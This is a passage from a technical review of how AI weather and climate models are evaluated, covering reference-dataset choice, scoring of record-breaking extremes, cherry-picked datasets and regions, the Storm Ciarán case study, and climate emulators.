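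A misplaced storm counts against a forecast twice, as a miss where the storm struck and as a false alarm where it was forecast but did not strike (Kasteleyn, Maier and colleagues, 2026, *PhysMetrics.Weather*). Meteorologists call this the double penalty. An AI model can avoid both penalties by blurring the storm. The blurring grows with the range of the forecast because the model uses its own output as input for the next step.

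HRES solves the equations of motion from one starting state, so it produces one possible future rather than the average of all of them. If that future were a random draw from all the possible ones, its expected squared error would be $2\sigma^2$, twice that of the average, and its RMSE would be 41% higher. The actual difference is probably smaller, because HRES starts from the best available estimate of the current weather. But an AI model can still have a lower RMSE than HRES without containing any more information about the weather.

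Olivetti and Messori found signs of this smoothing. In five-day forecasts, the AI models underestimated the hottest temperatures in North America by around 2 °C on average, and HRES generally reproduced the range of extreme values best. Kasteleyn and colleagues measure smoothing directly by splitting the wind field into waves of different lengths and finding the wavelength below which a forecast has less than half the real energy. They also check whether a forecast creates or destroys air over its ten days, which RMSE does not show.

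### ERA5 as a yardstick

A score also depends on what researchers treat as the truth. The two common choices for global forecasts both come from ECMWF. One is ERA5, the reanalysis on which most AI models train. The other is the operational analysis, the estimate of current conditions from which HRES starts. ERA5 comes from an older version of ECMWF's model on a 31 km grid, while the operational analysis for 2022 came from a newer version on a grid of about 9 km. The two datasets differ noticeably over mountains, along coasts and in the tropics.

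An AI model trained on ERA5 learns to reproduce both the weather and ERA5's peculiarities. *Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) measures the effect by scoring two-day temperature forecasts over land for 2020 against each reference in turn. In the table, FuXi is an AI model from Fudan University, the errors are RMSEs in °C, and the last two columns cover only the heat records that appear in ERA5.

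| Model | All cases, scored on ERA5 | All cases, scored on the analysis | Heat records, scored on ERA5 | Heat records, scored on the analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRES | 1.60 | 0.96 | 2.27 | 0.87 |
| GraphCast | 0.98 | 1.36 | 1.42 | 1.40 |
| Pangu-Weather | 1.08 | 1.33 | 1.48 | 1.42 |
| FuXi | 1.02 | 1.41 | 1.42 | 1.49 |

GraphCast's error over all cases is 39% lower than that of HRES when the forecasts are scored against ERA5, but 42% higher when the same forecasts are scored against the analysis. Scoring against the analysis favours HRES because HRES starts from that analysis and comes from the same modelling system.

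Many researchers therefore score each model against its own reference, ERA5 for the AI models and the analysis for HRES. Scored this way, HRES and GraphCast are almost level in the table, at 0.96 and 0.98. This avoids penalizing either model for differences between the datasets, but the two are no longer forecasting the same thing.

Developers can also change which reference data favor an AI model by training it further. Wessel and colleagues compared a GenCast trained only on ERA5 with the operational version, which had further training on the analysis. The ERA5-only version clearly beat ECMWF's ensemble when scored against ERA5, but did worst of all the models when scored against the analysis. The operational version clearly beat the ensemble against the analysis, but the two were much closer against ERA5.

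Which events count as extreme also depends on the dataset. Van Velthoven and colleagues compared ERA5 and the analysis with the highest ERA5 values from 1979 to 2019 for each place and calendar month. In 2020, ERA5 exceeded those values 7,754 times and the analysis 4,102 times, but only 2,548 of these cases were common to both. Switching datasets can therefore change most of the test cases in a study of record heat.

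### Conflicting results on extremes

*Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) is the best-known warning about AI forecasts of extremes. It defines a record as a value beyond anything in ERA5 from 1979 to 2017 for the same grid cell and calendar month. Over land, 2020 had 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records. Each grid cell and time is counted separately, so a single heatwave can produce many records.

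Zhang and colleagues found that GraphCast and FuXi forecast temperature better than HRES at most lead times when scored over all cases. When only record-breaking heat, cold and wind were scored, HRES had lower errors at almost every lead time, and the gap was widest in the first few days. The AI models forecast too few records, and their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which a record was broken. Zhang and colleagues compared this to a soft cap on the forecasts near the most extreme value in the training data. They concluded that AI models struggle to extrapolate, whereas the equations in HRES hold at any temperature. They found the same pattern in forecasts for 2018.

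In a press release from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT, 2026), co-author Sebastian Engelke said that for the most extreme events "physics-based models remain indispensable".

Olivetti and Messori had found results more favourable to AI. They scored the hottest, coldest and windiest 5% of cases in 2020, and GraphCast had significantly lower errors than HRES worldwide at most forecast ranges for all three. However, HRES was better for heat in North America and East Asia, and GraphCast did noticeably worse on the coldest 1%.

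The studies disagree partly because they tested different events. The top 5% of cases are far more common than records, so the training data contain many like them. The reference data may also contribute, since Olivetti and Messori scored every model against ERA5 in their main test, while Zhang and colleagues scored HRES against its own analysis. But that can't explain the whole disagreement, because Zhang and colleagues also scored HRES and operational versions of GraphCast and Pangu-Weather against the same analysis, and HRES still did better on records.

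In *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events*, Biegert, Allen and colleagues (June 2026) asked how much information each forecast contains, whatever its raw numbers. They converted each forecast into a set of probabilities based on what had happened after forecasts of the same value. If days with a forecast of 36 °C usually reach 38 °C, the converted forecast centres on 38 °C. The only constraint is that a higher forecast must never lead to a lower expected temperature.

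They then scored these probabilities with a version of the CRPS that counts only the part of the distribution beyond the record. With ERA5 as the truth, GraphCast beat HRES in 2020 on every kind of monthly record, including air pressure and rainfall, at every forecast range.

This method measures a model's potential score, because Biegert and colleagues fitted the conversion to the same year that they scored. As a check, they fitted the conversion for Pangu-Weather and HRES to 2018 and 2019 and applied it to 2020. The ranking mostly held for the highest and lowest 1% of values. At more extreme thresholds, the gap between potential and achieved scores generally widened for both models.

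### The forecaster's dilemma

Zhang and colleagues calculated errors only over cases in which an extreme occurred, as did Olivetti and Messori. This rewards exaggeration, because someone who forecasts a record heatwave every day will never miss one, and the score leaves out the days when no extreme occurred. A forecaster then has to choose between giving an honest forecast and getting a good score, which Lerch and colleagues named the forecaster's dilemma in 2017.

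Selecting cases in this way also makes the best possible forecast look biased. Suppose tomorrow's temperature is equally likely to be 36, 38, 40 or 42 °C, and the record is 39.5 °C. The best single forecast for squared error is the average, 39 °C. If researchers keep only the days that break the record, the remaining outcomes are 40 and 42 °C, and the forecast is 2 degrees too low on average. If they keep only days above 41 °C, it is 3 degrees too low.

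This forecaster's underestimate grows with the margin, the same pattern Zhang and colleagues observed, even though the forecaster knows everything there is to know. Van Velthoven and colleagues prove the general result and conclude that a growing underestimate, though consistent with a cap, is not by itself evidence of one.

Zhang and colleagues added two tests to address this dilemma. The first accounted for false alarms by comparing how many real records each model predicted with how many of its predicted records came true. The second used only cases in which HRES and the operational GraphCast both predicted a record, whether or not one occurred. HRES performed better in both tests.

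Van Velthoven and colleagues ran similar tests on a coarser grid, and the ranking for heat again depended on the dataset used for scoring. When HRES and GraphCast both forecast a heat record two days ahead, GraphCast had the lower error on ERA5 (1.07 °C, versus 1.31 °C for HRES), while HRES had the lower error on the analysis (0.90 °C, versus 1.09 °C for GraphCast). For wind records that did occur, HRES had the lowest error whichever dataset they used to select the records and whichever they used to score the forecasts.

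### Two weighted scores for the same forecasts

In October 2026, Biegert and Zhang, whose earlier papers had reached opposite conclusions, published a joint study with colleagues, *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* It compared HRES with Pangu-Weather, GraphCast and Microsoft's AI model Aurora. The forecasts ran from one to ten days ahead, from 708 start times in 2022, a year none of the AI models had trained on. The study started all four models from ECMWF's analysis and scored them against the same analysis. The records were again monthly, from ERA5 for 1979 to 2017, over land outside Antarctica.

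With the data fixed, only the scores differed. Let $x_i$ be the forecast, $y_i$ the outcome and $t_i$ the record to beat, and let $r_i$ be 1 if the outcome broke the record and 0 if it did not. The outcome-weighted error, which is the kind that Zhang and colleagues had used, is

$$\text{owMSE}=\frac{\sum_i r_i\,(x_i-y_i)^2}{\sum_i r_i}$$

Every case without a record has $r_i=0$, so false alarms drop out.

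The threshold-weighted error, which Taggart proposed in 2022, averages over all cases but counts only the part of each error that concerns values beyond the record. Measure the forecast and the outcome from the record, so that $u_i=x_i-t_i$ and $v_i=y_i-t_i$. For heat and wind, each case then contributes

$$
s_i=\begin{cases}
(u_i-v_i)^2 & \text{hit: } u_i>0,\ v_i>0\\
v_i^2 & \text{miss: } u_i\le 0,\ v_i>0\\
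u_i^2-2u_iv_i & \text{false alarm: } u_i>0,\ v_i\le 0\\
0 & \text{no record forecast or observed}
\end{cases}
$$

For cold records, the signs of $u_i$ and $v_i$ are reversed.

This score does not treat misses and false alarms equally. Take a record of 40 °C. If the forecast is 38 and the temperature reaches 42, then $u=-2$ and $v=2$, and the miss contributes $2^2=4$. If the forecast is 42 and the temperature reaches only 38, then $u=2$ and $v=-2$, and the false alarm contributes

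$$2^2-2\times 2\times(-2)=12$$

Both forecasts are wrong by 4 degrees and have an ordinary squared error of 16, but the penalty for the false alarm is three times the penalty for the miss. The same ratio holds for any two errors of equal size $a$ on opposite sides of the record, since the penalty is $a^2$ for the miss and $3a^2$ for the false alarm.

The extra term in the false-alarm formula, $-2u_iv_i$, removes the reward for exaggeration. Suppose 38 and 42 °C are equally likely, so the honest forecast is their average, 40. Forecasting 40 contributes 4 if the record falls and 0 if it does not, an average of 2. Forecasting 41 contributes 1 if the temperature reaches 42 and 5 if it reaches 38, a worse average of 3. Without the extra term, the false alarm would contribute only 1, so forecasting 41 would average 1 and score better than the honest forecast.

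The factor of three is a by-product of this design and is unrelated to the consequences of a missed heatwave or a needless warning.

### Misses and false alarms

The two scores produced opposite rankings. HRES was generally best for heat, cold and wind at all ranges when measured by outcome-weighted error, as Zhang and colleagues had found. When measured by threshold-weighted error, Aurora was generally best, and HRES did much worse than all three AI models at longer ranges.

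The table shows why. A miss is an observed record that the model did not forecast. The false-alarm column gives the share of forecast records that did not happen, not the share of ordinary days with a false warning. The last column gives the share of each model's threshold-weighted error that comes from false alarms. All figures combine the five forecast ranges, which run from one to ten days.

| Records | Model | Records missed | Forecast records that were false alarms | Forecast records per observed record | Error due to false alarms |
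|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat | HRES | 47% | 65% | 1.52 | 86% |
| | Pangu-Weather | 82% | 50% | 0.37 | 31% |
| | GraphCast | 70% | 50% | 0.60 | 59% |
| | Aurora | 73% | 29% | 0.38 | 19% |
| Cold | HRES | 49% | 46% | 0.95 | 65% |
| | Pangu-Weather | 94% | 43% | 0.10 | 9% |
| | GraphCast | 70% | 37% | 0.48 | 35% |
| | Aurora | 65% | 22% | 0.45 | 10% |
| Wind | HRES | 62% | 62% | 0.99 | 77% |
| | Pangu-Weather | 96% | 76% | 0.18 | 28% |
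| | GraphCast | 91% | 68% | 0.27 | 33% |
| | Aurora | 90% | 36% | 0.15 | 6% |

For every 1,000 heat records that occurred, HRES forecast about 1,521, of which 531 were right and 990 were false alarms. Aurora forecast 380, of which 268 were right and 112 were false alarms. HRES correctly forecast 263 more records than Aurora but also produced 878 more false alarms.

The outcome-weighted error does not count the 990 false alarms, which are the main weakness of HRES. The threshold-weighted error penalizes them heavily, which favors models that rarely forecast a record. Pangu-Weather missed 94% of cold records and 96% of wind records, yet at longer ranges it often had a lower threshold-weighted error than HRES.

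### Similar information, different calibration

A thermometer that always reads 3 degrees too low is badly calibrated, but it contains as much information as an accurate one, because anyone who knows about the fault can add 3. Biegert and colleagues separated these two qualities in the October study. They recalibrated each model by replacing every forecast with the average outcome after similar forecasts, subject to the rule that higher forecasts keep higher values. They could then split the threshold-weighted error into three parts:

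$$\text{error}=\text{uncertainty}-\text{discrimination}+\text{miscalibration}$$

Uncertainty is the error from always forecasting the average outcome, and it is the same for every model. Discrimination is how much the recalibrated forecasts reduce this error, so it measures how much information the model contains. Miscalibration is the error that recalibration removes.

Discrimination was similar for all four models, though consistently lowest for Pangu-Weather. The models differed mainly in miscalibration, which rose steeply with forecast range for HRES and stayed much lower for the AI models. HRES and the better AI models were therefore roughly equally good at identifying when a record was likely, but they forecast different numbers of records. The AI models forecast too few records of every kind. HRES forecast too many heat records and about the right number of cold and wind records, though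 many of those cold and wind forecasts did not come true.

"Miscalibration" is a slightly unfair word for HRES. In this calculation, a forecast is well calibrated if it equals the average outcome, which is what squared-error training is designed to produce. HRES is meant to describe one realistic future, and realistic futures include extremes that often don't happen.

Zhang and colleagues' result holds, but it supports a narrower claim than the paper's title makes. When a record occurs, the HRES forecast is usually closer to it than the AI models' forecasts are, partly because HRES forecasts records more often in general. The result doesn't show that the AI models lack the information to predict records.

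The evidence that AI is better at extremes is also mixed. In the June study, GraphCast beat HRES on every kind of record after the forecasts were converted to probabilities. In October, with a similar conversion, HRES was best at short ranges, and Aurora and GraphCast beat it only for some records at longer ranges. The reason for the difference is unclear because the two studies used different years, grids and yardsticks. Biegert and colleagues acknowledge that the October yardstick slightly favours HRES. They add that Aurora was trained on data from 2018 to 2020, after the period that defined the records, so its training data included some record-breaking weather.

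### Ensembles beyond the record

Comparing ensembles avoids much of this trouble, because the AI and physics-based systems are then both designed to describe the full range of possible outcomes. Researchers can focus the CRPS on extremes by raising every forecast and observed value below the record to the record, then calculating the score as usual for all cases. This removes differences below the record but still penalizes false alarms, where an ensemble gives a high chance to a record that doesn't occur.

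Zhang and colleagues expected AI ensembles to have similar problems with extrapolation, since the ensembles train on the same historical data. According to Physics World, the team is now testing them. Two other groups published results in October 2026, and both contradict this expectation for heat.

Wessel and colleagues used the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and what happened (1 for a record, 0 for none). For heat records three days ahead, GenCast scored 21% better than ECMWF's ensemble, and WeatherNext 2 scored 24% better. The statistical correction improved the ensemble's score by 14%, so GenCast's lead over the corrected ensemble was larger for records than for temperature in general.

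Depending on the forecast range, 39 to 45% of heat records were hotter than all 50 members of the ECMWF ensemble, compared with 11 to 21% for GenCast and 9 to 17% for WeatherNext 2. A simple correction reduced the ECMWF figure to 9 to 16%, so by this measure the corrected ensemble did about as well as the machine-learning models.

These results use ECMWF's analysis as the truth, and on ERA5 the AI models' advantage was inconsistent. Wessel and colleagues therefore scored the forecasts against readings from 5,778 weather stations. Both ERA5 and the analysis incorporate station readings, but neither AI model trained directly on those readings. For station heat records, GenCast's Brier score was 7% better than the ECMWF ensemble's at 72 hours and 16% better at 84 hours, while WeatherNext 2's was 10% and 19% better. These gains are smaller than those measured against the analysis, but they do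 not depend on a dataset that either the AI models or the ensemble had learned to reproduce.

Van Velthoven and colleagues tested four AI ensembles on heat, cold and wind in 2022, using ERA5 as the truth. In two-day forecasts of records, the AI ensembles scored 18 to 34% better than ECMWF's ensemble for heat and 34 to 41% better for cold. At ten days, the gains shrank to 2 to 10% for heat and 9 to 17% for cold. For wind, three of the AI ensembles scored 16 to 19% better at two days, but a small version of GenCast scored 29% worse.

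After the switch to the analysis, the three models trained only on ERA5 generally did worse than ECMWF's ensemble on heat records. They did better than the ensemble again in most cases for records broken by a wide margin, but those comparisons rest on very few events. On ERA5, temperatures exceeded the heat record by more than twice the usual year-to-year variation at only 28 combinations of place and time in the whole year.

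About 99% of WeatherNext 2's improvement on heat records at a two-day lead time came from cases without a record, where it gave a record less probability. When records did occur, its ordinary CRPS was 3% worse than that of ECMWF's ensemble. Fewer false alarms are useful, but they do not mean better warnings of the heatwaves that occur. For the most extreme cold, by contrast, all four AI models also did better on the records that occurred.

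A local record may also fall within the range of a model's training data. A temperature that breaks the record in London may be ordinary in Madrid, and global training data include both cities. Van Velthoven and colleagues point out that the atmosphere can also be in a state unlike any in the training data without breaking a record. Good forecasts of local records are therefore only indirect evidence that AI models can extrapolate.

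### Choosing a forecast

The right score depends on the consequences of forecast errors. An electricity trader planning for ordinary days may want the smallest average error, in which case a smooth forecast is no drawback. The same forecast may be useless to a network operator who needs to know how strong a storm's winds could be.

For someone who acts only on a single forecast, the October figures give a rough rule for heat records. Compared with Aurora, HRES raises about 3.3 extra false alarms for each extra record it catches (878 divided by 263). HRES is therefore the better choice if a missed record does more than 3.3 times as much harm as a false alarm, and Aurora is better if it does less. The October study's threshold-weighted score would be a poor guide for a hospital or a fire service, because it treats false alarms as the more serious mistake.

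Users can also change how they read a forecast. Aurora underestimates extremes, so a city could issue its heat warning when Aurora forecasts a temperature within a degree or two of the record. The city would catch more records but also issue more false alarms. It would have to choose the margin using past forecasts and local measurements, then test it on later years.

An ensemble makes the choice easier because it gives a probability. If protective action costs $C$ and prevents a loss of $L$, it is worth acting when the probability $p$ of the event satisfies

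$$p\,L>C\qquad\text{or}\qquad p>\frac{C}{L}$$

Suppose a city can open cooling centres for €20,000 and expects them to prevent €200,000 of harm in a record heatwave. It should open them whenever the chance of a record exceeds 10%, even if the average forecast is well below the record.

This works only if the probabilities are reliable. Wessel and colleagues found that heat records occurred about 1.5 times as often as ECMWF's raw ensemble predicted three days ahead, so the city would often act too late. Records occurred only 0.72 times as often as the statistically corrected ensemble predicted, so the city would act too readily. For GenCast and WeatherNext 2, the ratio of observed to predicted records was close to 1.

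Those ratios come from ECMWF's analysis, and a city should check them against its own weather station. At the stations, about half of heat records were still hotter than any member of the AI ensembles had forecast, compared with 62 to 63% for ECMWF's raw ensemble.

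## Results from chosen regions, events and datasets

Every test covers only certain places, years or datasets, so a model can beat a strong baseline on a clean test and still do badly in another country. Some researchers cherry-pick, reporting only the cases where their model does well. Others use whatever data they can get, which come mostly from rich countries. This is honest, but it can mislead readers just as badly, because a good score in Denmark is weak evidence that a model will work in Chad.

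### Four datasets out of thirteen

In *Cherry-Picking in Time Series Forecasting*, Roque, Soares and colleagues (2024) measured how much the choice of datasets can change the ranking of forecasting methods. They ran 13 methods on 13 widely used datasets, which included tourism, retail sales, road traffic and readings from electricity transformers. Seven methods were classical, such as exponential smoothing, which gives recent values more weight than old ones, and six were neural networks. They ranked the methods by percentage error on subsets of the 13 datasets, varying the subset size, and looked for the subsets on which each method ranked highest.

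Papers that propose new methods typically use three to six datasets. With four, 6 of the 13 methods (46%) could come first and 10 (77%) could make the top three, depending on which datasets were chosen. With three, 7 could come first and 12 could make the top three. Using six datasets instead of three cut the risk of identifying the wrong method as best by about 40%, but 10 methods could still make the top three. Informer, a transformer, ranked anywhere from first to last on individual datasets, yet a researcher could present it as the best method on as many as five of them.

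These figures describe what a determined researcher could do, not what researchers have done. None of the datasets contains weather, and only the transformer readings come from the power industry. But the arithmetic behind the result applies to any field. Suppose a new method is exactly as good as its only rival, so each has an even chance of winning on any dataset. If the researcher names four datasets in advance, the chance of winning on all four is $(1/2)^4$, or about 6%. A researcher who runs all 13 and reports four wins needs only four wins somewhere, and the chance of that is

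$$1-\frac{1+13+78+286}{2^{13}}\approx 0.95$$

The numerator counts the ways to win on none, one, two or three datasets.

*The UCR Time Series Archive* (2018) shows with real data how choosing datasets can make a bad method look good. The archive's curators modified a standard way of comparing time series by deleting the first quarter of every series, a change with no merit. They then found 20 datasets on which the modified method always beat the baseline, though it was no improvement on the full archive. They point out that an outsider can't tell whether someone chose a subset before or after seeing the results.

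Cherry-picking can be unintentional. Roque and colleagues also use the term for a random choice of too few datasets, and *Rethinking Multimodal Time-Series Forecasting Evaluation* (2026) shows why such a choice is a problem. It drew 20 random subsets of each size from a pool of 190 variables. With 10 to 40 variables, about as many as most existing benchmarks of its kind contain, the models' scores overlapped so much that their ranking could change substantially from one draw to the next. In *Evaluation Choices Decide the Forecasting Leaderboard*, Islam and Mohammed (2026) kept the data, methods and period fixed, varied only the evaluator's decisions, and still got different winners.

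There is also evidence that model rankings can carry over to other datasets. In *QuitoBench* (2026), the order of the models had a correlation of 0.865 with their order on an unrelated benchmark, where 1 would mean the same order. This is good agreement, but the top places could still change. Errors carry over much less well than rankings. The models' average error was 3.64 times lower on the easily predictable series than on the hard ones, so a researcher who picks easy series will report a low error with any method.

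### Where the data are

Climate researchers can rarely sample locations at random. *The Rise of AI in Weather and Climate Information* (Mozaffari, Duarte and colleagues, 2026) describes how unevenly measurements are spread around the world. Flux towers, which record the carbon dioxide, water and energy passing between land and air, are mostly in Europe and North America, but researchers use their data to train models that map carbon exchange worldwide.

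ERA5 has no gaps, so it is easy to overlook where observations are sparse. In those places, its values depend more on the underlying physics-based model, and its rainfall comes mainly from that model everywhere. In the southern and central Amazon, reanalyses contain a drying trend that is absent from observational records, so an AI model could closely match ERA5 there and still predict rainfall incorrectly.

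Weather forecasts were already less accurate in poor countries before AI was used to make them. Linsenmeier and Shrader (2023), in *Global inequalities in weather forecasts*, found that physics-based temperature forecasts for a week ahead in rich countries were, on average, more accurate than next-day forecasts in poor countries. They attribute this gap to weather that is inherently harder to predict in some regions, and to poorer countries having fewer weather stations and weather balloons, which also report less often. Tests in Europe therefore use some of the best input data available to forecasters.

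### What a global average hides

Developers usually report one error for the whole globe. If region $r$ covers a share $a_r$ of the Earth's surface, the global mean squared error is

$$\text{MSE}_{\text{global}}=\sum_r a_r\,\text{MSE}_r$$

India covers about 0.6% of Earth's surface. If a model has a temperature error of 1.5 °C everywhere and its error in India then doubles to 3 °C, the global RMSE rises from 1.50 to 1.51 °C. Rounded to one decimal place, the global RMSE would not change, even though the larger error affects more than a billion people.

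*SAFE* (Masi and Balestriero, 2025) splits the errors of six AI weather models by country or territory (231 in all), by income group, and by land and water. The errors are for 2020 forecasts of temperature about 1.5 km up and of 500-hectopascal geopotential, measured against ERA5. In 12-hour forecasts, four of the six models did worst in low-income countries, apart from one near-tie. But in forecasts of two days or more, every model's error rose with income.

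This is probably mostly due to geography, though Masi and Balestriero call it a bias against high-income countries. Many rich countries lie in the middle latitudes, where temperature and pressure change more from day to day than in the tropics. As with the SolarBench sites, a low error may only mean that the weather is easy to forecast, so a study of fairness needs a baseline for each place. Suppose a model is wrong by 1 °C in a tropical country where climatology is wrong by 1.2 °C, and by 2 °C in a northern country where climatology is wrong by 4 °C. The model's error is twice as large in the northern country, but its skill score is 0.50 there and 0.17 in the tropical one.

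Comparing an AI model with a physics-based one at each location controls for differences in weather between regions. *Whose weather is it?* (Olivetti and Messori, 2025) compares ECMWF's AI model, AIFS, with its physics-based model, HRES, using ERA5 as the truth. AIFS was better across most regions and income groups, but it worked best in densely populated, high-income areas. Mozaffari and colleagues cite this result as a serious concern about fairness.

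The pattern may not be stable. *Does better mean better forecasts for everyone?* (Ben Bouallègue, Janoušek and Olivetti, 2025) compared AIFS with ECMWF's physics-based model on near-surface temperature in the summer of 2025, this time using ECMWF's analysis as the truth. AIFS was more accurate at more than half of the grid points. In the northern middle latitudes it was more often the better model over flat land, possibly because more stations there supply data for the forecast. High-income areas in the north were, if anything, less likely than average to benefit. The link with income was weak and seemed to reflect the difference between land and sea.

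Differences by latitude are more consistent. *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (Messori, Lau and colleagues, 2026) reviews 73 studies and reports that AI models tend to beat physics-based ones on temperature extremes in the tropics but do worse at high latitudes. This may be because developers weight errors by latitude in training, which favours the equator. *Assessing Monotone Dependence* (2025) finds the same pattern for rainfall when comparing GraphCast with HRES, and suggests that the developers of physics-based models, who mostly live in the middle latitudes, may have neglected the tropics.

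NeuralGCM, a Google model that combines physical equations with neural networks, showed the opposite pattern in the 108 forecasts examined in *Track-Dependent Links between Tropical Cyclones and Extratropical Predictability* (2026). It was worse than ECMWF's ensemble in the tropics for the first few days, but matched or beat it outside the tropics after day four.

A national average can hide failures too. *MAUSAM* (Gupta, Sheshadri and Suri, 2025) tested seven AI models over India against 458 weather stations. Errors in temperature and wind were 15 to 45% larger against the stations than against ERA5. Some of that gap is unavoidable, because a station measures one spot and a model predicts the average over a grid cell about 25 km wide. For rainfall, three models followed the national daily total well, even three days ahead, but did not do so in individual states. At three days, GenCast missed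 most of the rainfall peaks in Kerala and exaggerated those in Maharashtra. State errors with opposite signs partly cancel in the national total.

The ranking of the models also depended on the year tested. In the 2024 monsoon, GraphCast forecast rainfall most accurately one day ahead, and AIFS did better at longer ranges. In the 2022 monsoon, GraphCast did better at most ranges.

### What one storm can show

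Storm Ciarán crossed the English Channel on 2 November 2023. It killed at least 16 people across northern Europe and cut off electricity to about 1.2 million households in northern France. *Do AI models produce better weather forecasts than physics-based models?* (Charlton-Perez, Dacre and colleagues, 2023) compared forecasts of the storm from four AI models: Pangu-Weather, GraphCast and two versions of FourCastNet. All four started from ECMWF's analysis two days before the winds peaked, and their training data ended before 2023.

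| Source | Lowest pressure at the end of the forecast (hPa) | Peak wind (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| ECMWF's analysis | 954 | 34 |
| ERA5 | 954 | 30 |
| Six physics-based forecasts | 950–953 | 30–40 |
| Four AI forecasts | 951–955 | 25–26 |

The AI models predicted the storm's track and depth accurately but made large errors in its winds. Loss estimates often assume that damage grows with the cube of the amount by which wind speed exceeds a threshold. With a threshold of 20 metres per second, chosen here for illustration, a wind of 34 metres per second would do about 16 times as much damage as one of 25.5.

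One storm is enough to disprove the general claim that a model that forecasts a storm's track and pressure well will also forecast its winds well. A detailed case study can also rule out explanations. Charlton-Perez and colleagues checked forecasts made with ERA5's own physics-based model, which has a similarly coarse grid, and found that its winds were not too weak, as the AI models' were. The resolution of the training data therefore can't be the whole cause. They traced the weak winds to a temperature boundary near the storm's centre that the AI models made too gradual, an error that a global average over a whole year would not have revealed.

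One storm can't show how often the fault occurs. Even if Ciarán had been chosen at random from all windstorms, one failure in one trial would be consistent with any failure rate from about 3% to 100%, at 95% confidence. Researchers instead chose it for its severity, so false alarms on other days don't count, which is the forecaster's dilemma again. Charlton-Perez and colleagues say that ranking the four AI models on a single case would be premature.

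Case studies of extreme weather can favour either machine-learning or conventional models, depending on the event, models and baselines chosen. Messori and colleagues describe how GraphCast and AIFS predicted the Dubai rainfall of 2024 up to eight days ahead, although it was about twice the highest amount in the region's training data. Two studies of the Texas freeze of February 2021 used different models and baselines and reached different results. Huang and colleagues found that Aurora fell increasingly behind the American GFS model as the forecast range grew to seven days, while Pasche and colleagues found that Pangu-Weather and GraphCast beat HRES at several ranges.

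In the 73 studies, physics-based models usually predicted the peak winds of storms better than AI models did, and Ciarán does seem to have been typical in this respect. But Messori and colleagues add that newer AI models, such as ensembles and high-resolution regional models, keep more fine detail and often outperform physics-based models on wind. The four AI models in the Ciarán study belong to an earlier generation.

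### When a local test is the right one

Some models are meant for only one region. *Building Machine Learning Limited Area Models* (2025) presents AI models for areas around Switzerland and Denmark and compares their forecasts with station readings there. Forecasters in those areas need the models to work locally, so a local score is more informative than a global one.

The best example of a justified local test is a study of forecasts for the start of India's monsoon rains, which farmers need in order to decide when to plant. *Decision-oriented benchmarking to transform AI weather forecast access* (Masiwal, Aitken and colleagues, 2026) tested six AI models and ECMWF's physics-based model against rain-gauge data. The baseline was climatology, the average onset date in each part of the country. The forecasts started on fixed dates, twice a week from May, instead of a few days before each known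 onset, so the test could also detect false alarms.

In central India, most models predicted onset dates about two days more accurately than climatology at ranges of up to 15 days. From 16 to 30 days, most were no better than climatology. No model was best across all regions and scores. GraphCast, one of the strongest models on global scores, was the only one that did worse than climatology at the longer range in every test period, on both average error and false alarms.

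The monsoon begins once a year, so 2019 to 2024 provided only six onsets. Masiwal and colleagues therefore added 1965 to 1978, years before most of the models' training data begin. The models looked more skilful over the longer period, mainly because climatology's error was about a day larger. They report results for both sets of years, so readers can see how much of the gain depends on the choice of years.

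They also explain how they chose two models, AIFS and NeuralGCM, for forecasts that the Indian government sent to 38 million farmers in 2025. They dropped GenCast because it was too slow to test on enough past years, and FuXi because in some summers it predicted no onset. They left out areas where dry spells often follow the first rains. They did select regions and models, but their reasons concern the farmers' needs, and anyone can check them.

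A local purpose justifies testing in one region, but not choosing favourable stations or years within it. The inputs must also be realistic. *IndiaWeatherBench* (2025), a benchmark for models of India alone, discloses that its tests use true values for some supporting inputs, which a working forecaster would not have. Conclusions must also be limited to the region tested, since even the power-cut models trained on 12 states predicted customer numbers less accurately in the thirteenth.

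Readers can't see a researcher's motives, but a paper can give them enough to judge the selection:

- where, when and for what decision the model is meant to work;
- the rule for choosing the places, years or events, and whether the researchers fixed it before they saw any results;
- which available datasets they left out, and why;
- the result for every place they tested, next to a local baseline and the number of stations behind it;
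- for a single event, how the same model did on similar days when nothing happened.

Messori and colleagues also want every model in a comparison to start from the same data and to be scored against independent data, such as station readings. *Suitable Measures for the Potential Operational Utility of AI NWP Rainfall Forecasts* (2026) uses independent data for Africa, where ERA5's rainfall is unreliable, scoring forecasts against three separate rainfall datasets.

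The rule for choosing cases can be one sentence long. The 40-county threshold in the power-cut study, for example, lets anyone with the same records check whether a storm is missing. If a paper reports four datasets where a dozen were available and gives no reason, readers should bear in mind that a different four might have produced a different ranking.

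## Climate models built with AI, tested outside the training record

Climate emulators are most useful for conditions nobody has measured, such as the atmosphere above an ocean several degrees warmer than today's. Nobody can check a projection for 2080 against observations yet, so developers usually show that their emulator reproduces the past. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the emulator trained on a record that already contains the warming it reproduces.

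### Two explanations for the same warming

In recent decades the ocean has warmed, carbon dioxide has risen and the land has warmed, all roughly together. Suppose that the warming of the land, $\Delta T$, depends on the warming of the ocean, $\Delta S$, and the rise in carbon dioxide, $\Delta C$:

$$\Delta T = a\,\Delta S + b\,\Delta C$$

In an invented record, the ocean warms by 0.5 °C, carbon dioxide rises by 60 parts per million and the land warms by 0.9 °C. Weights of $a=1.2$ for ocean warming and $b=0.005$ for carbon dioxide fit this exactly, with 0.6 °C due to the ocean and 0.3 °C due to carbon dioxide. But $a=0$ and $b=0.015$ fit it just as well. If the ocean then warms by 4 °C and carbon dioxide stays the same, the first pair of weights predicts 4.8 °C of warming on land and the second predicts none.

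Holding back years for testing doesn't help show whether a model can extrapolate if the same relationship holds in those years, and it helps even less if they fall in the middle of the record. ACE2-ERA5, an emulator from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), was trained on 1940 to 1995 and on most years since 2011. *AI Climate Emulators Reproduce Their Parents' Temperature Extremes but Lose Land Memory* (2026) therefore tests the emulator's hot days on 2001 to 2010. Those years are new to the emulator, but its training data include both cooler and warmer decades, so it doesn't have to extrapolate.

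### The AI model intercomparison project

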